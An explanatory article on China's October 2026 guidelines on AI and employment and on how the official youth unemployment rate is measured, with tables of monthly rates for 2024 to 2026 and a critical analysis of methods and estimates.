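# Youth unemployment and AI adoption in China before the October 2026 employment guidelines

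## The October 2026 guidelines and the figures cited with them

On 23 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council, China's central government, published guidelines on artificial intelligence (AI) and employment. Their stated aim is to gain more and better jobs from AI while slowing displacement, the loss of jobs or hiring because AI does tasks that people did. Press coverage cited five conditions in the Chinese economy alongside the guidelines: nearly one in five people aged 16 to 24 jobless, very large cohorts of new graduates, slowing growth, a core AI industry worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, and AI in use at over 30% of industrial enterprises. The core AI industry is the official category for firms whose main business is AI products and services, rather than firms that use AI in another business.

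The figures for the five conditions come from different sources and dates, and none of them appears in the guidelines. Taken together, the conditions suggest, but do not establish, that AI is taking work from young people just as more of them need it.

### The document

The title translates roughly as opinions on adapting to AI and helping to build an employment-friendly mode of development. Opinions (意见) are policy instructions from a higher body to lower ones and do not have the standing of a law. The document number is Guobanfa 〔2026〕 No. 29, and "Guobanfa" is the prefix for papers that the General Office issues. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reprinted the full text from the central government's website in *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026). The text ends with the General Office's name and the date 16 October 2026. The guidelines were published a week later, on a Friday, according to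 Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026).

The guidelines contain 18 tasks in six areas. Four tasks are about creating jobs through AI; three are about introducing AI in ways that preserve jobs; two are about education and training; three are about employment services; three are about labour rights, social insurance and pay; and three are about monitoring risks to employment.

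The guidelines gave editors material for both hopeful and alarming headlines. Yicai headlined its reprint with new room for AI jobs in emerging fields, while the Phoenix news site (凤凰网) headlined its own, *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), with slowing the replacement of workers. Both phrases are task headings in the document.

The guidelines are addressed to provincial-level governments and all ministries, commissions and agencies under the State Council. Local governments and departments are to carry out the tasks according to local conditions, with the human resources authorities and the development and reform authorities (the state's economic planners) coordinating at each level. The guidelines use the verb "encourage" (鼓励) eleven times and set no numerical target, which leaves those carrying them out a good deal of latitude.

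The guidelines also contain no statistics. The only numbers in the text are the document number, the date, the task numbers and the ordinals of Party congresses. The word for young people (青年) occurs once, in a task on AI training for graduates and other youth, migrant workers and the unemployed. The text does not mention youth unemployment as such. Reporters and commentators reasonably inferred the connection between the guidelines and the youth unemployment rate from the circumstances of the time.

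The Chinese authorities had meanwhile introduced separate measures for young jobseekers. *Youth Unemployment Resists Easy Fixes* (Jamestown Foundation, 2026) lists several: a February notice on training and internships for unemployed 2026 graduates, a programme of 28 April to train a million young people, and a State Council plan of 11 June that included a further skills drive for a million. Beijing Review (2026) also described a national action plan of 18 May to secure employment in key industries, find new sources of jobs and improve the quality of work.

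The June plan is the closest forerunner of the October guidelines. It covers the five years to 2030 and sets out the employment-first strategy, which gives jobs priority in economic planning. According to Global Times, it already provided for new forms of work in which people and AI collaborate, and for start-ups that apply AI. Huang (2026) reported in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that aims to develop new AI-related jobs* that the State Council also gave priority in the plan to stable employment in labour-intensive industries. The October guidelines therefore build on a four-month-old policy that already combined job creation through AI with protection from its effects.

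### The institutions

Several Chinese state bodies had a part in the guidelines or the figures, and their work is easily confused. The State Council is the executive branch, according to a note in Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology's translation of an earlier policy, State Council (2025). That policy, issued in August 2025, set out AI Plus, an initiative to spread AI through the economy. The first task in the October guidelines is to implement AI Plus in depth. The State Council is therefore promoting AI adoption, meaning a firm's use of AI in any part of its work, as well as responding to it.

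The General Office, the State Council's secretariat, signed and issued the guidelines with the council's consent, so reports that "the State Council" issued them are right in substance.

The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security is responsible for employment services, vocational training, social insurance and labour relations. On 27 January 2026 it announced that it was drafting a document on the impact of AI on the job market (Li, *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*, 2026). At the same briefing, the ministry's spokesman, Cui Pengcheng, spoke of building an "employment-friendly mode of development", a phrase later used in the title of the guidelines, according to the news site Huanqiu (环球网, *聚焦稳就业保权益 一揽子民生政策将出*, 2026). The ministry probably did much of the drafting, and the General Office's signature then gave the guidelines authority over other ministries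 too.

The briefing also included the official count of new urban jobs, which was 12.67 million in 2025. The government uses this count for its yearly job-creation target, but it does not measure the net change in employment. The count can therefore be large while youth unemployment is high, as it was in 2025 and 2026.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology makes policy for manufacturing, software and telecommunications, including both the firms that sell AI and the factories that adopt it. It also promotes the use of AI in these industries. In September 2026 it published a plan for AI in the software industry, which Yicai (第一财经) presented as a way to make that industry's growth employment-friendly.

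The National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) runs the monthly labour force survey, calculates unemployment rates from it, and compiles the economic growth figures. It has no role in job placement or AI policy. The Ministry of Education supplies the number of graduates.

### Where the five figures come from

Two of the five figures came from Xinhua, the state news agency, on the day of publication. Its report *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about 179 billion US dollars) in 2025, with over 6,200 AI companies. Xinhua attributed the figures to "official figures" without naming a ministry, publication or method, and did not explain whether the sum is revenue, output or some other measure. The industry ministry is the most likely source, given its responsibilities.

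In the next sentence of the report, Xinhua said that more than 30% of manufacturing enterprises with yearly main business revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025. It gave no source for this figure. The revenue threshold is the one that defines an above-scale enterprise in Chinese industrial statistics, so the figure leaves out the many small workshops below it. The figure is often quoted as "over 30% of industrial enterprises", which drops the threshold and widens manufacturing to industry, a category that also includes mining and utilities in Chinese statistics.

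Xinhua's report contains no youth unemployment rate, graduate number or growth rate. Global Times gave none of the five figures, and neither did Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (27 October 2026), which includes comments from several Chinese academics. The other three conditions came from separate statistical releases and the wider economic press.

The Ministry of Education put the number of graduates in 2026 at 12.7 million, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026). The figure is a projection, since the South China Morning Post covered the announcement in late 2025, when the students were still in their final year. Beijing Review called the cohort a record and put the increase over 2025 at 480,000, which implies about 12.2 million graduates in 2025 and growth of just under 4%.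 The number of graduates is among the better documented of the five conditions, although some graduates may not be looking for work.

Slowing growth usually appears in the list without a number. Gross domestic product for the first three quarters of 2026 reached 107.1 trillion yuan, 4.6% more than a year earlier, according to headlines of 20 October alongside 中新网's *国家统计局公布9月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026), a China News Service report on unemployment. The government's target range for the year was 4.5% to 5%, and growth had averaged above 5% over the previous three years, as a commentator noted in 环球网's *把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇* (2026). Growth had therefore slowed but was still within the target range, close to the bottom.

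The phrase "nearly one in five" comes from press coverage, not from the NBS, which publishes the youth unemployment rate as a percentage to one decimal place. The rate is the unemployed share of the urban labour force aged 16 to 24, excluding students. The labour force includes only people who have a job or are looking and available for work, so the rate does not mean that nearly one in five of all young people are unemployed.

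On 21 October, two days before the guidelines came out, the NBS released the September rate. It was 18.0%, down 0.9 percentage points from the month before, 中新网 reported, which puts August at 18.9%. "Nearly one in five" fits the August rate better than the newer September one. The difference is small, but the phrase obscures the recent fall from the summer peak. Xiao Ning, who heads the NBS department for population and employment statistics, attributed the July and August rises to the graduation season and the September fall to graduates gradually starting jobs.

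The choice of month can alter the impression far more than this. In June the rate had been 14.9%, or roughly one in seven.

Forecasts of youth unemployment close to 20% had already been in the news since July. ChinaTechNews.com quoted Zhaopeng Xing, an economist at the bank ANZ, who expected the rate to approach 20% within two months because of an oversupply of labour. His forecast turned out a little high. In Taiwan, TechNews 科技新報's *法人：畢業潮加 AI 衝擊，中國青年失業率恐重返 20%* (2026), which credited Bloomberg for the report, warned in its headline that the rate could return to 20%.

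In September, Cheng (2026) reported the new peak for the financial news outlet Caixin in *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*. It is a record only in the current series, because the older series, which included students, had gone above 20% before the NBS changed its method. Even in the current series, August 2026 seems to have tied the record, because the South China Morning Post gave the same rate, 18.9%, for August 2025.

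The figures also differ in age. When the guidelines appeared, the September unemployment rate was two days old and the growth figure was only slightly older. The two AI figures described 2025, with adoption measured at the end of that year, almost ten months before the guidelines. AI use was spreading quickly, so if anything the adoption figure understates how many firms were using AI by October.

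Commentators had linked these conditions well before the guidelines appeared. Record numbers of graduates look for a first job within a few months of one another, and firms with weak sales tend to stop hiring before they dismiss staff, which hurts people who do not yet have a job. The junior posts that remain may consist largely of work that AI can now do. In PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum pointed to software development and multimedia creation as fields where almost anyone with AI tools can perform tasks that once took special training. Xing named both weak domestic demand and AI in the workplace in July. In September, *和AI搶飯碗 中國失業率雪上加霜* (盧, 2026) summarised for Taiwanese readers a New York Times report that AI was worsening a situation already made bad by record numbers of graduates and a slowing economy. Bloomberg Law's *Unemployment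 Spikes for Key Chinese Age Group as AI Use Spreads* (2026) had in April added spillovers from the war in Iran to the pressures on workers aged 25 to 29. In the September figures, unemployment among people aged 30 to 59 held at 3.9% while the youth rate was more than four times as high. This is consistent with new workers struggling to find jobs because of AI, but equally consistent with a large graduating class and a weak economy in which AI plays no part.

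## What the youth unemployment rate counts

The youth unemployment rate, 18.0% in September 2026, comes from a simple division. If U is the number of unemployed and E the number of employed, both urban, aged 16 to 24 and not students, then:

youth unemployment rate = U ÷ (E + U) × 100

The unemployment rate leaves out students and also young people who have finished their education but neither work nor look for work. Suppose that of 100 urban people aged 16 to 24, 60 study, 30 work, 6.6 look for work and 3.4 do none of these. The unemployment rate is 6.6 ÷ 36.6, or 18%, although only 6.6% of the age group is unemployed. The rate can also change without anyone gaining or losing a job. If two of the jobseekers stop looking, it falls to 13%. If instead the 3.4 inactive people start looking, it rises to 25%.

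Real headcounts are available for spring 2023, when the rate still included students who worked or looked for work. TMTPost's *China's Urban Youth Jobless Rate in April Hits Record High of 20%* put the young urban labour force at 32.19 million people, with 25.87 million employed and 6.32 million unemployed. That is a rate of 19.6%, within rounding of the 19.7% that the NBS published for March. In May, NBS spokesman Fu Linghui put the whole urban age group at more than 96 million, according to the website of China's State Council. The unemployed therefore made up 6.6% of urban youth, the same share as in the invented example.

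### Who is employed and who is unemployed

Interviewers visit households from the 10th to the 16th of each month and ask about the week from the 3rd to the 9th, with other dates around long holidays. The source is the NBS's *劳动力调查制度* (2021), which contains the rules and questionnaire for the 2022 survey. If the schedule has not changed, the rate released on 21 October 2026 describes early September.

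Anyone who worked at least one hour for pay or profit in that week counts as employed, even if the work was an odd job. An hour of unpaid help in a relative's business also counts. People away from their jobs are counted as employed if they are on ordinary leave, expect to return within a month of stopping work, or still draw wages.

A person without work counts as unemployed if they have looked for a job in the previous three months and could start a suitable one within two weeks. People waiting for an agreed job that begins within three months follow the same route through the questionnaire as jobseekers, so a graduate who signs a contract in spring for a job starting in September may count as unemployed in July.

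The availability test excludes few people, because interviewers are instructed to record "able" unless something such as a recent birth or medical treatment makes work impossible. The search test matters far more, though it is fairly easy to meet. Asking relatives about openings, reading job advertisements and preparing for a recruitment examination all count as searching. Someone revising for the civil service examination can therefore be counted as unemployed, while someone revising for admission to a master's course is outside the labour force.

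These tests follow the general definition of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. According to the NBS's notes on international indicators, that definition counts people as unemployed if they are without work, are available for it and have taken specific steps to find it in a recent period. Each country chooses the period. Japan uses one month, and the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany use four weeks, according to *Definitions of unemployed* (2026), a table from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT). China's three-month period counts more people as unemployed than a four-week one would, so this part of its definition raises the rate. The 2025 edition of the survey rules shows that by then interviewers were also asking about job search in the past month, which would allow a closer comparison.

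China and Germany both count people as employed if they work at least one hour a week, although critics sometimes describe the rule as a Chinese device for hiding unemployment. In China, Germany and Britain, people must be available to start work within two weeks to count as unemployed.

### The sample and the meaning of "urban"

Under the National Bureau of Statistics' sampling plan for 2026 to 2031, *2025年劳动力调查大样本轮换抽样方案*, the survey covers about 340,000 households a month, about 254,000 of them urban. Each household takes part for two months, drops out for ten and returns for two more. Half of the households in any month therefore also took part the month before, which makes estimates of monthly change more reliable than they would be with two entirely separate samples.

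The NBS aims for a relative error of about 2% in the overall urban unemployment rate, at 90% confidence. On a rate of 5.3%, that is roughly 0.1 percentage points either way. The plan sets no such target for the youth rate, which is bound to be less precise because young workers and jobseekers are a small part of the sample, so a change of a few tenths of a point in the youth rate may be only sampling error.

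The NBS also replaced the whole sample in 2026. It added new households between April and June and dropped old ones between May and July, and from July the figures used only the new sample. The changeover ended as youth unemployment began its summer rise. The new sample could have shifted the rate slightly, but a large effect is unlikely because the August 2026 rate from the new sample matched the August 2025 rate from the old one.

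"Urban" refers to where people live, regardless of their household registration (*hukou*), which ties many migrants to their home villages. According to the 2017 edition of the survey rules, it covers the cities and towns in a classification that the State Council approved in 2008. A young migrant in a factory dormitory in Shenzhen is part of the urban sample. The sample excludes soldiers in barracks, prisoners and boarders at secondary schools.

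A migrant who then loses that factory job and goes home to the village drops out of the urban rate, with or without new work. The NBS surveys about 85,000 rural households a month, but the youth rate it publishes covers only urban areas. Zhang Xi, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in *就业监测体系构建与宏观调控* (2023) that China needed labour force participation figures and a national unemployment rate that includes rural workers and migrants. Zhang also wanted the NBS to release more of its technical documents and survey data. Outsiders currently cannot check how the NBS weights the survey answers.

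### The 2023 suspension and the new series

The government began publishing unemployment rates by age in 2018, when the youth rate was around 10%, according to the Nippon.com article *Disengaged Youth Threaten China's Great Rejuvenation*. The pandemic and the property slump pushed it up, and in June 2023 it reached 21.3%, the highest and last figure in the older series.

The NBS suspended publication on 15 August 2023, saying that the economy and society were changing and that labour statistics needed "further enhancement and optimization" (Cheng Si, *NBS suspends release of youth unemployment rate*, 2023). Fu Linghui, who announced the decision, pointed to the growing number of students. He gave no timetable for a new method, according to the University of Erlangen–Nuremberg commentary *New Statistics amid Youth Employment Crisis?*. A month later Fu announced "a marked improvement" in youth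 employment but still withheld the rate, according to Bloomberg's *China Says Youth Employment Improving But Provides No Proof* (2023). Suspending the series at a record high and then reporting an improvement without figures did not help the bureau's credibility.

Publication resumed on 17 January 2024 with a rate of 14.9% for December 2023. The new series left out students, and the NBS added a rate for people aged 25 to 29. Kang Yi, the head of the NBS, explained the changes at a press conference covered by the Shanghai news site Kankanews. The urban population aged 16 to 24 included, on average in 2023, nearly 62 million students and about 34 million non-students. Kang argued that a student's main task is to study, so the old rate mixed students who wanted part-time work with young people who had left education and needed a job. The NBS added the older age group, he said, because many people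 are still settling into work at 24, soon after graduating.

Sceptics replied that the improvement came mainly from the change in method. One expert told Newsweek that removing students from the count had caused the drop. BNN Bloomberg (2024) pointed out that the NBS had not published earlier rates calculated with the new method, so nobody could check how much of the drop the change explained.

TMTPost reported that of the 6.32 million young people unemployed in spring 2023, 3.86 million had already graduated and the other 2.46 million were mainly members of the class of 2023 looking for jobs. This weakens Kang's argument, because most of the students whom the new method removed from the unemployed were, at least that spring, about to leave education and wanted a proper job.

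How much removing students lowers the rate depends on how many of them had jobs, because the calculation also excludes working students. The NBS has not published that number. The table shows the effect for four guesses at it, assuming all 2.46 million were students and using Kang's figure of 34 million non-students.

| Students with jobs (assumed) | Unemployment rate without students | Non-students neither working nor looking |
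|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 4.3 million |
| 4 million | 15.0% | 8.3 million |
| 8 million | 17.8% | 12.3 million |
| 12 million | 21.8% | 16.3 million |

With students included, the rate from the same headcounts was 19.6%. Excluding students lowers the rate unless more than about 10 million of them, or one in six, had jobs. If 4 million did, the change of method alone would have lowered the rate to about 15%, roughly where the new series began. The sceptics were therefore probably right that the new method produced much of the drop.

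The NBS's method only partly matches international practice. Guosen Securities (2024), a Chinese brokerage, noted that the ILO recommends counting students as unemployed if they meet the usual tests, and that the European Union does so. The United States counts students who say they are available for work. Canada leaves out full-time students who are looking for full-time jobs. The Chinese method goes further than Canada's because it also leaves students with jobs out of the count of employed people.

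The two series cannot be joined into one line because they cover different people and have no month in common from which to work out a conversion. The older series also stops in June, as students graduate, while the new one starts in December, when the summer wave of jobseekers has subsided. The gap between 21.3% and 14.9% combines a change of method, a change of season and any real change in youth employment between those months. Kang's averages for 2023 suggest that the NBS could already tell students from non-students in that year's survey answers, so it could probably have calculated the new rate for the earlier months.

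For the same reason, youth unemployment was not necessarily lower in August 2026, when the rate was 18.9%, than in June 2023, when it was 21.3%. The older method might have produced a higher or lower figure for August 2026.

### Young people the rate leaves out

The unemployment rate's largest gap is its omission of young people who have stopped looking for work. After three months without searching, they are no longer counted in the labour force, and the rate falls as if they had found jobs. Interviewers ask people whether they want to work and why they are not looking, and one listed answer is that they do not expect to find anything suitable. The NBS could therefore estimate the number of these discouraged workers from its own survey. BNN Bloomberg noted that the NBS did not publish even the share of young people in the labour force.

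Further study has a similar effect on the rate. Some graduates who cannot find a suitable job enrol in a master's course instead, and the rate does not count them while they are students. This may be a good choice for them, but it can lower the rate without any increase in hiring.

Other young people count as employed although they have little work or poor-quality work. The Nippon.com article describes graduates who do casual jobs through online platforms while looking for a permanent one. A graduate who works one delivery shift in the survey week counts as employed. The questionnaire covers whether people with jobs want longer hours and could start them within two weeks. This is the usual way of measuring underemployment, but the answers do not affect the unemployment rate.

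People counted as "employed" can include platform workers in precarious conditions. Fan (2026), in *Youth Employment in China*, cites a 2021 survey of 688 platform workers aged 16 to 24, in which 43.5% had no labour contract. Most kinds of social insurance covered fewer than half of them, although coverage was better for medical care and work injuries. The survey is small and five years old, so it is a poor guide to how many young people do such work in 2026.

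### Zhang Dandan's estimate

In July 2023 Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, calculated that the youth unemployment rate for March 2023, including hidden unemployment, could have been as high as 46.5%. The official rate was 19.7%. The calculation appears in *ACTUAL youth unemployment rate in China could be twice as high*, an English translation of Zhang's article for the magazine Caixin. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that the claim set off a public debate about the official data despite curbs on negative portrayals of the economy.

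Zhang started from NBS data. Of about 96 million urban people aged 16 to 24, 25.7 million had jobs, 6.3 million were unemployed and 64 million were outside the labour force. Of these 64 million, 48 million were students, which left 16 million who were neither studying, working nor looking for work. Most of them, Zhang wrote, were "lying flat", a popular term for opting out of the competition for jobs, and lived on their parents' money. Adding all 16 million to the unemployed gives:

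(16 + 6.3) ÷ (16 + 6.3 + 25.7) = 46.5%

Zhang called the result a maximum, and it is correct only if all 16 million were really unemployed. Some must have been ill, disabled or looking after children, and others will have been preparing for postgraduate entrance examinations. If only half were discouraged jobseekers, the rate would be 36%, and if only a quarter were, it would be 29%. Zhang gave no evidence on how many wanted a job, so it is unclear how far below the maximum the true rate was.

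The 16 million figure may be too high. Kang later put the total number of non-students at about 34 million. If 16 million of them were outside the labour force, only 18 million were in it, and the 3.86 million unemployed who had already graduated would make the unemployment rate among non-students 21%, higher than any rate in the new series up to September 2026. The 16 million figure would also mean that about 12 million students, or almost one in five, had jobs, as in the last row of the table. That is possible under a one-hour rule, but it seems high.

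An estimate of around 8 million fits the later data better. It corresponds to a non-student unemployment rate of 15%, close to the first value in the new series. With that estimate, Zhang's formula gives a maximum of 36%. The calculation is rough because it combines headcounts from one season with a yearly average and a December rate. But even 8 million is about twice the number of graduates and school-leavers whom the NBS counted as unemployed, so Zhang is still right on the central point that the official rate leaves out a large group of young people without work.

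The NEET rate is the share of all young people who are not in employment, education or training, whether or not they are looking for work. In the invented example it is 10%, since 6.6 people are looking for work and 3.4 are not working, studying or looking for work. For urban China in 2023, the rate would be between 12% and 13% if the inactive group were 8 million, and about 21% if it were Zhang's 16 million.

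China publishes no official NEET rate. Fan reports an ILO model estimate of 11.23% for people aged 15 to 24 in 2025, down from 16.98% in 2005 and well below the world average of over 20%. The estimate covers villages as well as towns, so it doesn't directly test either figure, but it is much closer to the lower one. It also calls for caution because Fan elsewhere quotes a NEET rate of 20.4% for East Asia, where most young people are Chinese, and the two numbers are very unlikely to both be right if they measure the same thing.

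An official NEET rate would make the monthly unemployment figures easier to interpret. A young person who gives up looking for work is no longer counted in the unemployment rate but is still counted in the NEET rate. If unemployment fell while the NEET rate held steady, it would be more likely that young people had stopped looking for work than that they had been hired.

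## How youth unemployment moved from 2024 to October 2026

The official youth unemployment rate rose from an average of 15.8% in January to October 2024 to 16.6% in the same months of 2025, then only slightly, to 16.8%, in 2026. The overall urban unemployment rate averaged 5.2% in those months of 2026, the same as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026).

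| Month | Ages 16–24, 2024 | Ages 16–24, 2025 | Ages 16–24, 2026 | Ages 25–29, 2026 | Ages 30–59, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 14.6 | 16.1 | 16.3 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| February | 15.3 | 16.9 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| March | 15.3 | 16.15 (average with April) | 16.9 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| April | 14.7 | 16.15 (average with March) | 16.3 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| May | 14.2 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| June | 13.2 | 14.5 | 14.9 | n/a | n/a |
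| July | 17.1 | 17.8 | 17.9 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| August | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| September | 17.6 | 17.7 | 18.0 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| October | 17.1 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| November | 16.1 | 16.9 | not yet published | not yet published | not yet published |
| December | 15.7 | 16.5 | – | – | – |

All the figures are NBS rates in per cent and exclude students. The average for March and April 2025 is calculated from Fan's full-year mean of 16.65%. The 2026 rates come from reports on each month's release, such as Reuters' *China's youth jobless rate rises to 16.9% in March* (2026), 东方财富网's *国家统计局发布2026年5月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026) for May and 第一财经's *国家统计局发布2026年7月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026) for July. The latest report, 东方财富网's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026), appeared on 18 November. The NBS had not published the November rates by early December.

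### The yearly cycle

Youth unemployment is lowest in June and highest in August, mainly because of the academic calendar. The count excludes students, so they enter it when they graduate in June and July, according to TrendForce's *China* (2026), a data provider's description of the series. The June survey covers the first days of the month, when most of the graduating class is still enrolled.

Suppose that in June the labour force contains 100 young people, 15 of them unemployed. By August, another 30 have joined as new graduates, and 10 of these graduates have no job yet. The unemployment rate has risen from 15% to 19.2% (25 out of 130), although none of the original 100 has lost a job. As the graduates find work over the following months, the rate falls again.

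This summer jump hardly affects older age groups. From June to July 2024, the youth rate rose by 3.9 percentage points, while the rate for ages 25 to 29 rose by 0.1 points and the rate for ages 30 to 59 fell by 0.1, according to China Policy's *youth unemployment rate rise in July*. A sudden economy-wide downturn would probably have raised all three.

Youth unemployment often has a smaller rise around the Spring Festival, the lunar new year holiday, when many people change jobs. NBS spokesman Fu Linghui said the holiday was why overall urban unemployment was higher in January and February 2026 than in December, according to Xinhua's *China's job market generally stable in first two months* (2026). Single months early in the year are hard to compare because the date of the holiday changes. In 2025 it fell in late January, and youth unemployment rose to 16.9% in February, according to The Standard's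 *China's youth jobless rate rises to a two-year high in February*. In 2026 it fell in mid-February, and the youth rate did not reach 16.9% until March.

Youth unemployment averaged 16.4% over the first four months of 2026, compared with 16.3% over the same months of 2025. The February 2026 rate was 0.8 points lower than a year earlier, but the improvement did not last. Caixin's *China Youth Jobless Rate Falls to 16.1%, Extending Decline* (2026) presented the February rate as a bright spot that departed from the usual seasonal pattern.

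Because the seasonal cycle is so strong, only comparisons with the same month of another year are reliable. Monthly changes alone would suggest an improving job market in June 2026 and a crisis in July. The rate fell for three months in a row up to June, but it was still higher than in June 2025, according to Caixin's *China's Youth Jobless Rate Falls Again in June, but Labor Pressures Persist* (2026).

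Even same-month comparisons are valid only within the current series. In the older series, which included students, the rate was usually already rising in June and peaked in July, because students could count as unemployed before they graduated. Trading Economics' *China Youth Unemployment Rate* (2026) lists 21.3% in June 2023 as the record high and 13.2% in June 2024 as the record low, but these rates come from different series.

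### The summer rise and the June low

| Year | June | August | Rise from June to August | Fall from August to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13.2% | 18.8% | 5.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 2025 | 14.5% | 18.9% | 4.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 2026 | 14.9% | 18.9% | 4.0 points | 1.7 points |

Xiao Ning of the NBS said in October that the rate had risen less in July and August than a year earlier, 中新网 reported. That is correct, but the peak was no lower. The summer rise was 1.6 points smaller in 2026 than in 2024 because the June rate was 1.7 points higher, while the August rate was only 0.1 points higher.

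The higher June rate suggests that more young people who left education some time ago are out of work, even at the point in the year when youth unemployment is lowest. By June, the previous year's graduates have had most of a year to find jobs, and few of the new class are counted yet. The rise of 1.7 points in two years is too large to be explained by sampling error. The last 0.4 points could be sampling error, although the May rate also rose, from 14.9% in 2025 to 15.6% in 2026.

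The smaller summer rise looks like better news for new graduates. With the proportions from the invented example and no change among other young people, the 2024 figures would mean that 37% of new graduates in the labour force had no job in August, compared with 32% for the 2026 figures. The exact percentages depend on how many graduates join the labour force, but the share without a job would fall from 2024 to 2026 under any realistic assumption about their number.

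That does not prove that graduates found jobs more quickly. Some may have started a master's course or stopped looking for work, and other young people may have had more success finding jobs over the summer. The 2026 rise also differs little from the 2025 rise, and the NBS completed its change of sample between June and August 2026. The summer rise shrank more between 2024 and 2025, from 5.6 to 4.4 points.

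### The forecast of a rate near 20%

In July 2026, Zhaopeng Xing of ANZ forecast that youth unemployment would rise to close to 20% within two months. It rose and peaked when Xing expected, but about one percentage point lower.

The forecast was reasonable when Xing made it. The summer rise had averaged 5.0 points in 2024 and 2025, and adding that to June's 14.9% gives 19.9%. The rate stayed below 19% because the 2026 rise was smaller than either of the previous two. The smaller rise is evidence against the idea that a record class of graduates and the spread of AI made the summer of 2026 unusually bad for new jobseekers, although the rate doesn't count graduates who gave up looking.

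A May forecast by Trading Economics was further off, putting the rate at 17.7% by the end of the second quarter, almost three points above the actual June figure. No June rate in the current series had exceeded 14.5%, so the forecast seems to have underestimated the effect of the seasonal low.

### Autumn 2026 compared with autumn 2025

Youth unemployment in autumn 2026 was almost the same as a year earlier. The September rate was 18.0%, up from 17.7% in September 2025 (Chotimah, 2025, *China Youth Jobless Rate Hits 3-Month Low*). The October rate was 17.2%, down from 17.3% in October 2025 (Chotimah, 2025, *China Youth Jobless Rate Falls to 4-Month Low*). The two-month average was 17.6% in 2026 and 17.5% in 2025, a difference well within the likely sampling error.

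The following months may be more informative. The youth rate was only 0.2 points higher in October 2025 than in October 2024, but the gap had grown to 0.8 points by December. The rate fell to 15.7% by the end of 2024, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Youth Unemployment Rate Drops for Fourth Straight Month in December*, but only to 16.5% by the end of 2025, according to Chotimah (2026) in *China Youth Jobless Rate Drops to 6-Month Low*. Although the summer peaks were similar in both years, the rate fell more slowly after the 2025 peak. An October rate slightly below the previous year's is therefore weak evidence that youth unemployment has started to improve.

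### People aged 25 to 29 and 30 to 59

The rates for the two older groups can also be compared month by month:

| Month | Ages 25–29: 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Ages 30–59: 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6.2% | 6.9% | 6.8% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| February | 6.4% | 7.3% | 7.2% | 4.2% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| August | 6.9% | 7.2% | 7.5% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| September | 6.7% | 7.2% | 7.4% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
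| October | 6.8% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.9% |

Unemployment among people aged 25 to 29 is less than half the youth rate, but it has risen more steadily. From August to October it averaged 6.8% in 2024, 7.2% in 2025 and 7.4% in 2026. The youth average for the same months rose only from 17.8% in 2024 to 18.0% in 2026. In relative terms, unemployment rose by about 9% in the older group and about 1% in the younger.

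The 25–29 group also has a different seasonal pattern. In 2026 its rate peaked in March at 7.7%, a record according to Jing Daily's *Unemployment spikes for key Chinese age group as AI use spreads* (2026), although the NBS's separate series for this group begins only in December 2023. Most people in this group have already left education, so summer graduation affects them less, although postgraduates leaving university probably contribute to the small rise in August.

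The rise in unemployment among people in their late twenties suggests that the problem extends beyond the first few months after graduation. Some of those unemployed may be earlier graduates who never found steady work and are now over 24, while others may have lost jobs. The rates don't distinguish between these groups, and they also include people without degrees.

### The NBS's explanation and the August record

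Fu, who is also the bureau's chief economist, attributed the August 2026 rise in overall urban unemployment mainly to new graduates entering the labour market (滕, 2026, *国家统计局：8月全国城镇不包含在校生16-24岁劳动力失业率18.9%*). He emphasised that unemployment among people aged 30 to 59, whom the NBS treats as the core workforce, was 3.9%, the same as in July and in August 2025. He added that manufacturing employment was broadly stable and that employment in software and information technology services had risen markedly, but gave no numbers.

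In November he made the same case, saying that the overall rate had fallen for two months as seasonal effects faded and that the core rate had been 3.9% for four months (张, 2026, *10月失业率降到5.1%，就业大局稳住了*).

The seasonal explanation fits the timing of the summer rise and the autumn fall. It does not explain why the June rate was higher in 2026 than in either of the previous two years, since that comparison uses the same month each year. It also does not explain why youth unemployment is so high for the rest of the year. In May 2026, before the graduates entered the job market, the youth rate was 15.6%, almost four times the 4.1% rate for people aged 30 to 59.

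The stable core rate is less reassuring than it seems. It was also between 3.8% and 3.9% from July to October in both 2024 and 2025, so four months at 3.9% is normal for the season. The October 2026 rate was 0.1 points higher than in the two previous Octobers. The Malaysian newspaper The Star noted that official unemployment figures have tended to stay steady even when growth has swung sharply, and described gig work as a significant buffer against unemployment. Employment among older workers could also stay stable during a hiring freeze.

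The less favourable reading of 2026 relies on the record August peak that Cheng reported and on June's 14.9%, which *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* described as the highest for any June under the current method.

The June and August 2026 rates are both the highest for those months in the current series, but the series contains only three Junes and three Augusts. The August record means little by itself, because the three August rates differ by just 0.1 points. *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record Under New Methodology* (Ferreira, 2025) reported a rate of 18.9% for August 2025, up from 18.8% a year earlier, and the August 2026 rate was also 18.9%. The June record is stronger evidence of a worsening job market because the June rate has risen two years in a row, which is consistent with the higher rates in May.

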